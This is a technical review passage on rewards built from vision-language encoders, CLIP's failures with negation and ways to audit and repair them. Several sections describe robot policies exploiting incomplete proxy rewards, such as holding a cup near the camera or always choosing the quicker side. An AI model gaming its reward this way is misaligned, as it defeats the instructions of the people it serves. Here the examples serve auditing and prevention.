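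They also tested a judge in which a small vision-language model described each picture and a text encoder compared the description with the goal. It got at most 12 of 18 steps right and took about 400 times as long as CLIP. The model sometimes described progress that had not happened, such as reporting that a peg was partly inserted when it was lying on the table. When the prompt allowed the answer "No actions completed", the model gave that answer every time. Even with accurate descriptions, the text encoder still only measures how similar two sentences are, and it may confuse "the red cube is on the green cube" with the reverse. A language model that answers yes or no directly avoids that comparison, but an auditor should test it with matched true and false claims, as with the video judges.

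### What happens to an attribute that the reward leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about incomplete rewards. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of L attributes of the world, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The attributes compete for limited resources, so at the limit one can rise only if another falls. A robot maximises a proxy for the person's utility that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

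Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every ignored attribute is at its minimum there. If an ignored attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Suppose two attributes share ten units of effort, a + b = 10, and true utility is √a + √b. The best division is a = b = 5, which gives 2√5 ≈ 4.47. Optimizing a proxy that increases with a and ignores b leads to a = 10 and b = 0, which gives √10 ≈ 3.16. Early gains can be misleading. If the robot starts at a = 2 and b = 8 and keeps increasing a, the proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises from 4.24 to 4.47, returns to 4.24 at a = 8, and then falls to 3.16.

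In this example the loss is limited because b cannot fall below zero. The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit, which is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Utility can then fall below any given level if the minimum of an ignored attribute is low enough. With utility −e^(−a) − e^(−b) and the same constraint, the best division gives a utility of about −0.01. Optimising a alone gives about −148 if b can fall to −5, and about −22,000 if b can fall to −10.

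If the reward ignores which side a robot places a cup on, the robot's accuracy depends on whether one side is easier to reach. When both are equally easy, the reward favors neither, and the robot may choose the correct side half the time. Suppose instead that an episode lasts 100 steps and that the robot needs 30 steps to place the cup on the left but only 20 to place it on the right. It earns 0.25 per step before placing the cup and 0.30 per step afterwards. Going left earns 30 × 0.25 + 70 × 0.30 = 28.5 in total, and going right earns 29.0. A fully trained robot will always go right, so its success on "left" instructions falls to zero.

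The theorem also assumes that the proxy ignores the attribute completely, but even a weak dependence can help. If the proxy in the square-root example is √a + w√b, the robot chooses b = w²a. With w = 0.5, true utility is 4.24, which is 95% of the best possible value. With w = 0.1, it is 3.46. In the cup example, going left would give a higher score only if a cup on the wrong side scored at least 0.00625 less per step than one on the correct side.

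Stopping optimisation early can also prevent the loss, as the start of the path from a = 2 shows, but someone has to know when to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two other measures work under further assumptions. The robot can keep the ignored attributes at their current values, if it is able to avoid affecting them. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the proxy to include whatever matters most at the moment, provided they notice what it has left out.

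### Tasks that a per-step reward cannot express

Some failures would remain even if the encoder were perfect. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state), not on what happened earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

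Suppose a robot visits two tables in turn and has to put the cup to the left of the plate at one table and to the right at the other. At the second table, the state contains no record of the first. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards at the two tables, with L for left and R for right. The two correct plans earn r₁(L) + r₂(R) and r₁(R) + r₂(L), and the two wrong plans earn r₁(L) + r₂(L) and r₁(R) + r₂(R). Both pairs have the same sum, so the correct plans cannot both earn more than both wrong ones. Adding the position of the first cup to the state would solve this problem, and a reward machine adds the same kind of memory. A better encoder would not help. For a finite environment, Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

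*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) identifies three more kinds of task that a single Markov reward usually cannot express. The first combines several objectives in any way other than a weighted sum, for example by putting safety strictly before speed. The second involves caution, such as preferring a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The third concerns what the robot could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start state".

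These results require the reward to rank all policies correctly, which is a strict standard. Skalse and Abate also show that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. They prefer the stricter standard because training rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters. In practice, an approximation may be good enough. If a robot chooses from a finite list of policies, a large enough weight on safety ranks them exactly as a strict priority would.

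An auditor can tell the two kinds of failure apart by replacing the encoder's score with correct labels from people or a simulator. If no per-step reward based on those labels ranks the outcomes correctly, the problem is the per-step format. If one does, the auditor should re-examine the encoder and its score.

### A check to run before training

An auditor can test an encoder-based reward with a few hundred pictures before training a policy. For the instruction "put the cup to the left of the plate", the auditor collects pairs of pictures that differ only in the side and computes the gap

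Δ = R(correct side) − R(wrong side)

for each pair. The auditor then keeps the cup on the correct side and varies things that should not matter, such as the lighting, the background and the colour of the cup. The standard deviation σ of the reward across these changes is the noise. The ratio d = (average Δ)/σ compares the two. With an average gap of 0.01 and noise of 0.02, for instance, d is 0.5.

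The table shows what different ratios mean if the noise is independent and normally distributed. The last column gives the number of pictures per side needed to detect the gap 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. These numbers are only a rough guide to how hard the distinction is to learn, because a learning algorithm is not a significance test.

| Ratio d | Random correct picture outscores random wrong one (%) | Pictures needed per side |
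|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | no number is enough |
| 0.1 | 53 | 1,568 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 63 |
| 1 | 76 | 16 |
| 2 | 92 | 4 |

The auditor has to repeat the test for "right" with the same pictures. A score that is always higher for cups on the left, whatever the text, will pass the test for "left" but have a negative gap for "right". Training with this score as the reward would teach the robot to disobey instructions that say "right".

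Noise in the reward from things the robot cannot influence, such as lighting, averages out over many attempts, but changes it can cause are more dangerous because it can learn to cause them. If holding the cup close to the camera raises the reward by 0.03 and putting it on the correct side raises it by 0.01, the robot will learn to hold it close to the camera. The difference in reward between the correct and wrong sides should therefore be larger than anything the robot can gain by doing something else, including finishing sooner, which gained 0.00625 per step in the earlier example.

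The pictures should also include plausible wrong endings and unfinished attempts. The check by Zhang and colleagues included no wrong endings, such as a reversed stack, so a score that rated "red on green" and "green on red" the same might have passed. For rewards that take in video, the altered recordings of Huang and colleagues can be used to measure the gaps, and their reworded instructions can be used to measure part of the noise. Their Crafter reward had 98% precision on expert recordings, which is a reason to repeat the check early in training with pictures from the robot's own attempts.

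## Repairing the channel or narrowing what may be asked, with negation as the example

Once an audit has located a fault, the builder can repair the channel or stop accepting instructions the channel cannot carry. Negation is a good example of both options because researchers have tried many repairs for it, and the simplest need no training. The right choice depends on whether the encoder loses the word "no" or the reader fails to use it.

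### How CLIP fails at negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a set of about 79,000 examples built from photographs, videos and chest X-rays. In one task, a model searches for pictures that fit a caption such as "a beach with no people", and succeeds if the right picture is among its first five results. In the other, it chooses which of four descriptions fits a picture. On the four-way questions, most versions of CLIP scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The best result was 39%, by the original CLIP on COCO photographs, and a re-run in *HANCLIP* (2026) gave 39.40%.

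On one set of photographs, however, CLIP scored 82% when the correct description affirmed something and 3% when it negated something, so it was not guessing. This pattern fits a model that ignores "no", as in the tests by Kamath and colleagues. Given a photograph of a person, such a model prefers the description "No person is present in this image".

Medical models make the same mistake. *Bi-MCQ* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tested three chest X-ray models with the prompts "There is [disease]" and "There is no [disease]". It measured AUC, the probability that a random X-ray for which the prompt is true scores higher than a random one for which it is false. Guessing gives 0.5. A model that ignored "no" would rank the X-rays identically for both prompts, so its AUC for the second prompt would be one minus its AUC for the first, as in the last column.

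| Model | "There is" | "There is no" | "There is no", if the model ignored "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAD | 0.788 | 0.242 | 0.212 |
| MedKLIP | 0.687 | 0.340 | 0.313 |
| CARZero | 0.811 | 0.429 | 0.189 |

The negating word has almost no effect on KAD and MedKLIP. In NegBench's X-ray test, the accuracy of two other medical models fell by 15.8% and 33.2% when the choice depended on a negation.

The usual explanation is that captions rarely contain negation. Like Kamath and colleagues, *Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found few negation words in web captions. They appeared in 0.70% of LAION-400M captions and were often unrelated to the picture. Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, because radiology reports often state what is absent and models trained on them still mishandle negation. Kim and Lee also blame the contrastive objective, which does little to train a model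 to register the "no" before a disease's name.

### Does the word "no" reach the embedding?

Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, used activation patching to trace the word "no" through CLIP's text encoder. They copied internal vectors from sentences such as "There are no giraffes" into runs on the same sentences without the "no". In examples that CLIP got right, the effect of copying was concentrated at the position of "no" in the first three layers. Around layer 4 the effect moved to later tokens, and in the last layers it was at the end marker, whose vector CLIP uses as the sentence embedding.

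The text encoder's attention to "no" was about the same in the examples CLIP got right as in those it got wrong, so some failures must have another cause. One possible cause is the image encoder, since CLIP chose the correct sentence for 69% of all pictures but for 85% of those in which the object filled at least a tenth of the frame.

*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to negate 4,000 COCO captions, then trains a linear probe to tell the originals from the negated versions. Using the end marker's vector at layer 4, the probe was at least 99% accurate on held-out captions for all three CLIP models tested. The vector therefore encodes that a caption contains a negation, but the result does not show whether it also encodes what is negated, because the probe could succeed by detecting "no" or "without".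 An auditor can test this by training the probe to name the absent thing in pairs such as "a shirt but no logo" and "a logo but no shirt".

### Why a search score can rise without better negation

NegBench's search task accepts only one picture as correct, even if dozens of photographs fit "a clean kitchen with no person in sight". A model can also improve its score by getting better at finding kitchens. Sammani and colleagues therefore used a vision-language model to judge whether each result shows what the query affirms and whether it contains what the query rules out.

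The table gives their results for the top-ranked picture, in per cent. The last column, the second divided by the first, is the share of otherwise suitable pictures that also respected the negation. CoN-CLIP and the last model are versions of CLIP with extra training on negated captions.

| Model | Affirmed part correct | Both parts correct | Negation respected, if the affirmed part is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
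| CLIP | 47.2 | 40.3 | 85 |
| CoN-CLIP | 47.2 | 41.6 | 88 |
| NegCLIP | 62.0 | 53.1 | 86 |
| CLIP trained by Alhamoud and colleagues | 49.9 | 43.8 | 88 |

Sammani and colleagues find that only NegCLIP clearly beats the other models. Judging by the last column, it seems to get nearly all of its advantage from finding the right scene and to handle negation about as well as plain CLIP. Plain CLIP's 85% also shows how easy this test is. Few photographs of a skate park include a handbag, so most results satisfy "no handbag" by accident. A stricter test would include the unwanted object in half of the suitable pictures.

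### Matching the repair to the fault

| Repair | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the request positively | The system handles the positive wording | Some requests have no exact positive equivalent |
| Put unwanted things in a separate field | The generator recognises the unwanted thing by name | The exclusion applies to the whole picture |
| Subtract a score for the unwanted thing | The score ignores "no", but the image encoder detects the thing | The result depends on the weight |
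| Steer the embedding | The encoder registers negation too weakly | The push is the same for every request |
| Fine-tune the text encoder | The embedding does not make clear what is negated | Other abilities may suffer |
| Train a new reader | A probe can recover the negation from the frozen embeddings | It needs labelled examples |
| Replace the encoder | The embedding lacks the distinction | The reader usually needs retraining too |

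For attribute binding, LABCLIP's matrix and the dense similarity maps repair how the encoder's output is read. None of these repairs will help a robot policy that ignores its instructions, because such a policy needs different training.

### Asking for what is wanted

A user who wants X-rays without pneumonia can score every picture for "There is pneumonia" and take the lowest-scoring ones first. Reversing the ranking gives the same AUC for absence as the original ranking had for presence. For CARZero on the main X-ray collection, this raises the AUC from 0.429 to 0.811 without any training. Kim and Lee's fine-tuned version reached 0.836 with the negated prompt. On CheXpert, which was not used for fine-tuning, the reversed ranking scores higher than the fine-tuned model (0.923 against 0.896).

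Avoiding negation also helps automatic judges. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight vision-language judges with human annotators. Every judge agreed less with the annotators when asked "is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "is the bench wooden?". Agreement fell by 1.3 to 18.8 points on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Positive wording can help image generators even more. Elfatairy and colleagues tested eleven generator set-ups, and nine did worse with a single negated statement than with a single positive one. Accuracy on colour fell from 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". Since most possible colours are not red, leaving out "non-red" would probably have worked better. Across the benchmark, the picture showed exactly what the prompt ruled out for 41.5% of the failed statements.

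A language model can rewrite a prompt to avoid negation, turning "a shirt with no logo" into "a plain shirt". Some rewrites narrow the request, as when "a non-red cup" becomes "a blue cup", so the user should be able to see the rewritten prompt. The language model may also lose the negation. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tried seven language models as prompt writers, and all seven did worst with words such as "unlit", which a model can turn back into "lit".

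### A separate field for what to avoid

Many diffusion generators have a second text box, the negative prompt, for things that the picture should not contain. At each denoising step the network makes one prediction, ε₊, from the ordinary prompt and another, ε₋, from the negative prompt. It then uses

ε₋ + w(ε₊ − ε₋),

where a weight w above 1 moves the picture towards the first text and away from the second. The user types "logo" in the box, not "no logo", so the encoder doesn't have to represent negation.

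This field addresses a common failure. Gautam and colleagues gave six generators pairs of prompts, one with a negation and one without, and used automatic detectors to score how strongly the named thing appeared. Their index, the score for the positive prompt minus the score for the negated one, was at most 0.038 for three open generators and about 0.09 for GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image. Detector scores averaged only about 0.64 even for the positive prompts, so the index could not have come near 1, but these values are still very low. The generators almost never drew the thing for the negated prompt while leaving it out for the positive one, which suggests that they mostly ignore the negation rather than reverse the request.

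Neither this study nor NegT2IBench measured how much the separate field helps. Alhamoud and colleagues used it to make 10,000 pairs of test pictures, one with a given object and one without, but they also checked the results with an object detector. The field also cannot limit an exclusion to one object. If the user wants a red cup on a plate that is not red, putting "red" in the negative prompt steers the cup away from red too.

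### Subtracting the unwanted thing

A search engine can make a similar correction to its similarity score. Let s be a picture's similarity to the full request, n its similarity to the unwanted thing and λ the weight of the penalty. The corrected score is

s − λn.

Suppose someone searches for "a shirt with no logo". The scores below are invented.

| Picture | s | n | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
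| Plain shirt | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.27 | **0.19** | 0.11 |
| Shirt with a logo | 0.30 | 0.26 | **0.30** | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Blank wall | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.14 | **0.13** |

Without the correction, the shirt with a logo comes first. A weight of 0.5 puts the plain shirt first. A weight of 1 puts the plain shirt below the blank wall, because the plain shirt has some similarity to "logo" (logos often appear on shirts) and the penalty for that lowers its score too far. The plain shirt ranks above the other shirt when 0.10λ > 0.03 and above the wall when 0.14λ < 0.12, so any weight between 0.30 and about 0.86 works. If the logo were too small for the image encoder to detect, both shirts would have the same n and no weight would put the plain one first.

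If v, t and u are the vectors for the picture, the request and "logo", the corrected score is v·(t − λu). A search engine that keeps the weight λ fixed can therefore subtract λu from the request once and leave its stored picture embeddings unchanged.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, automated this correction in a module called CLIPGlasses. One part estimates the embedding of the negated thing from the sentence, and another chooses the penalty weight λ for each picture and sentence. It chose higher weights for "no" than for "may not be". A small classifier switches the penalty off for sentences without a negation, and CLIP stays frozen.

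CLIPGlasses scored 34.51% on NegBench's COCO questions, compared with 25.70% for CoN-CLIP, which was trained on the same data. These scores are not comparable with CLIP's 39%, because Xiao and colleagues report 10.20% for NegCLIP, while Alhamoud and colleagues report 28.6%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, fell only slightly, from 53.87% to 53.28%, while CoN-CLIP scored 50.98%. Xiao and colleagues note that the method cannot yet handle negations that are not visible, such as "not authentic".

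### Steering along a direction

The weights of Sammani and colleagues' probe define a direction in which negated captions differ from ordinary ones. Let w be that direction, scaled to length one, and h the end marker's vector at some layer. For queries with a negation, they replace h at every layer with

(1 − α)h + α‖h‖w,

where α sets the strength. They found that 0.13 worked best and that much larger values damaged the results.

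They tested this on 900 short queries over 25,000 photographs. According to the largest of three judges, steering raised the share of queries whose top result was fully correct from 44.9% to 54.3%, slightly above the 53.1% for Alhamoud and colleagues' fine-tuned model. The two smaller judges ranked the fine-tuned model higher, so the claim that steering beats every alternative is too strong for the top result, though it held for the average over the first five results. In a test of only ten unusual requests, such as "a book not made of paper", steering raised the number of correct top results from six to eight.

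The method needs very little data and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. But w is the same whether the user rules out a logo or a collar. Adding it at the last layer alone would favour much the same pictures in both cases. Any effect specific to the negated word must come from how later layers process the vectors steered earlier. An auditor should therefore check separately that steering improves "a shirt but no logo" and "a logo but no shirt".

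### Fine-tuning on negated captions

Park and colleagues produced NegationCLIP by retraining CLIP's text encoder on 229,000 picture-caption pairs. For most captions, a language model suggested an object that might plausibly be in the picture, a vision-language model confirmed that it was absent, and the language model then mentioned its absence in the caption. The rest came from questions about pictures where the answer was "no".

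The smallest CLIP model became more accurate at choosing between "there is" and "there is no" (from 70.97% to 80.15%) and between two parts of a picture (from 57.73% to 64.09%). Guessing gives 50% on both. Its ImageNet accuracy dropped by about one point. Ordinary search on COCO improved from 54.78% to 68.00%, probably in part because the new captions described COCO pictures.

Alhamoud and colleagues controlled for this kind of side benefit. They fine-tuned CLIP on ordinary captions, on captions with added negations, and on a mixture of negated captions and four-way questions. The table gives the COCO results in per cent.

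| Training data | Ordinary search | Negated search | Four-way questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Ordinary captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Negated captions and questions | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Training on negated captions raised the negated search score by 9.8 points, but training on ordinary captions had already raised it by 6.5. The improvement on four-way questions is better evidence that the negation itself helped, since ordinary captions lowered that score. Adding questions to the training raised it further, but the model had then been trained on the test's format, and it lost much of its gain in search.

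A repair can also work for one type of negation but not another. In *Omni-NegCLIP*, Xu (2026) distinguishes false captions that deny something in the picture from true captions that mention something absent. CoN-CLIP raised accuracy on the first type from 65.7% to 99.7% but lowered it on the second from 57.7% to 55.2%. NegationCLIP raised accuracy on the second type to 63.9% and hardly changed it on the first (66.2%). Xu trained on both types and reached 99.6% and 64.6%. The near-perfect scores on the first type mean little, because the negated caption is always wrong in CC-Neg, the test used for that type. A model can pass it by rejecting every caption that contains a negation, as Park and colleagues point out.

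It is uncertain how much a fine-tuned encoder helps an image generator. Park and colleagues put NegationCLIP into Stable Diffusion 1.4 without retraining the generator, and the share of pictures that showed the subject and left out the unwanted thing rose from 0.295 to 0.449. In SDXL it rose from 0.308 to 0.421, but a general score for following prompts fell from 0.849 to 0.802. The judge was an older model, mPLUG. Elfatairy and colleagues found that mPLUG scored only 16.0 for agreement with people, while their own scoring method reached 72.0. By their method, NegationCLIP raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 only from 14.5% to 14.9%. However, this average includes prompts without negation, and the negated ones concern attributes and relations, so it could have missed a real improvement at leaving out whole objects.

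### A new reader or a new encoder

Kim and Lee froze both of CARZero's encoders and trained only the reader, the cross-attention module that compares picture and text, using multiple-choice questions with affirmed and negated answers. The AUC for negated prompts rose from 0.429 to 0.781, which is 86% of the gain from training the encoders as well. They conclude that the frozen embeddings are insufficient, but the figures suggest that the embeddings held most of the necessary information and that the original reader could not use it. The benefit did not always carry over to other hospitals' pictures. Full fine-tuning raised MedKLIP's AUC for negated prompts to 0.822 on the main collection, but only from 0.480 to 0.490 on another.

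If the embedding lacks the distinction, the remaining option is a different encoder, usually a language model, which has been trained on far more negated sentences than CLIP. Alhamoud and colleagues found that LLaVA did much better than CLIP on the four-way questions, and suggest that its language model is the reason. But as in the earlier left-right comparison, LLaVA had access to more of the image encoder's output. It was also given all four answers together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the language model. LLaVA is also impractical for searching a large collection, because it has to process each picture together with the text.

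Using a language model as the text encoder does not guarantee that a generator will handle negation either. FLUX.2 uses one and was among the three open generators that scored at most 0.038 on Gautam and colleagues' index. The generator may have seen too few negated captions to learn what to do with a "no", even when the encoder preserves it. Before replacing the encoder and retraining, the builder should probe the current embedding to see whether it encodes what is negated.

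### When to ask back, restrict or refuse

If no repair is reliable enough, the system can detect negated instructions and handle them differently. The classifier in CLIPGlasses could detect them, as could a probe like Sammani and colleagues'. Searching for words such as "no" and "without" is simpler, but it misses negations like "unlit" and "hidden from view".

Suppose a household robot receives 1,000 requests a day, 20 of them contain a negation, and the detector is right 99% of the time on both negated and ordinary requests. The detector will miss one negated request every five days. It will also flag about ten ordinary requests a day, so a third of the robot's questions to the user will be unnecessary. Real instructions are more varied than edited captions, so the detector may do worse in practice.

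Asking the user a clarifying question is worthwhile when the probability of a mistake times the harm it would do exceeds the inconvenience of asking. If a wrong picture wastes a minute and a question takes ten seconds, the system should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in six. The question should state the system's interpretation in positive words ("Do you want a plain shirt?"), and the answer must not go through the faulty encoder. If the user replies "yes, without a logo" and the same encoder processes that sentence, asking has not helped. A button that selects a tested wording avoids this problem.

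Restricting the instructions makes sense when users need only a few exclusions. A menu might offer "no logo", "no people" and "no text", each linked to a positive wording or a detector that the builder has tested. An image generator can also make several pictures and discard those that fail a check. If each attempt has the 31.3% accuracy for negated colours, four independent attempts would produce at least one correct picture about 78% of the time. The real figure will be lower because a generator tends to repeat its mistakes on the same prompt.

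A system should refuse a request when a mistake would be serious or irreversible and the system has no tested way to carry it out. A kitchen robot that cannot reliably act on "no peanuts" should not accept the instruction and rely on a later check to catch the error.

### What to test again

CoN-CLIP shows why a repair needs more than the test it was designed for. It scored 99.7% on CC-Neg, yet on Sammani and colleagues' short queries its top result was correct only 30.7% of the time, against 44.9% for the CLIP it was meant to improve. Alhamoud and colleagues found that it gives negated captions nearly the same embedding whatever object they mention. After any repair, the auditor should rerun at least these tests:

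- **Negation in new wording.** The set should include true and false negated statements, words such as "unlit", and double negatives. HANCLIP's test sentences include "It is not true that the opposite of {caption} holds", which a system that treats every "not" as an exclusion will get wrong.
- **Requests without a negation.** Their results should stay the same, including for positive requests that name the same objects.
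- **Distinctions that worked before.** Left and right, counts, attribute binding and temporal order all share the embedding, so a change made for "no" can disturb them.
- **The complete system.** A better encoder score may not improve the pictures or the robot's actions. *Negation without Confusion*, a 2026 paper on repairing text embeddings for image generators, had people rank pictures by visual quality and naturalness as well as by whether the negated thing was absent.
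- **Thresholds.** In the shirt example, the correct picture's score falls from 0.27 to 0.19. A system that accepts only scores above 0.25, such as a reward for a robot, would now reject it.

The auditor should compare the old and new systems item by item, because the average can stay the same when 40 items are repaired and 40 others break. If 299 retested items show no new failures, the breakage rate is below 1%, by the same rule that required 59 trials without a mistake for 95% accuracy. Even that rate may be too high for an instruction whose failure could hurt someone.
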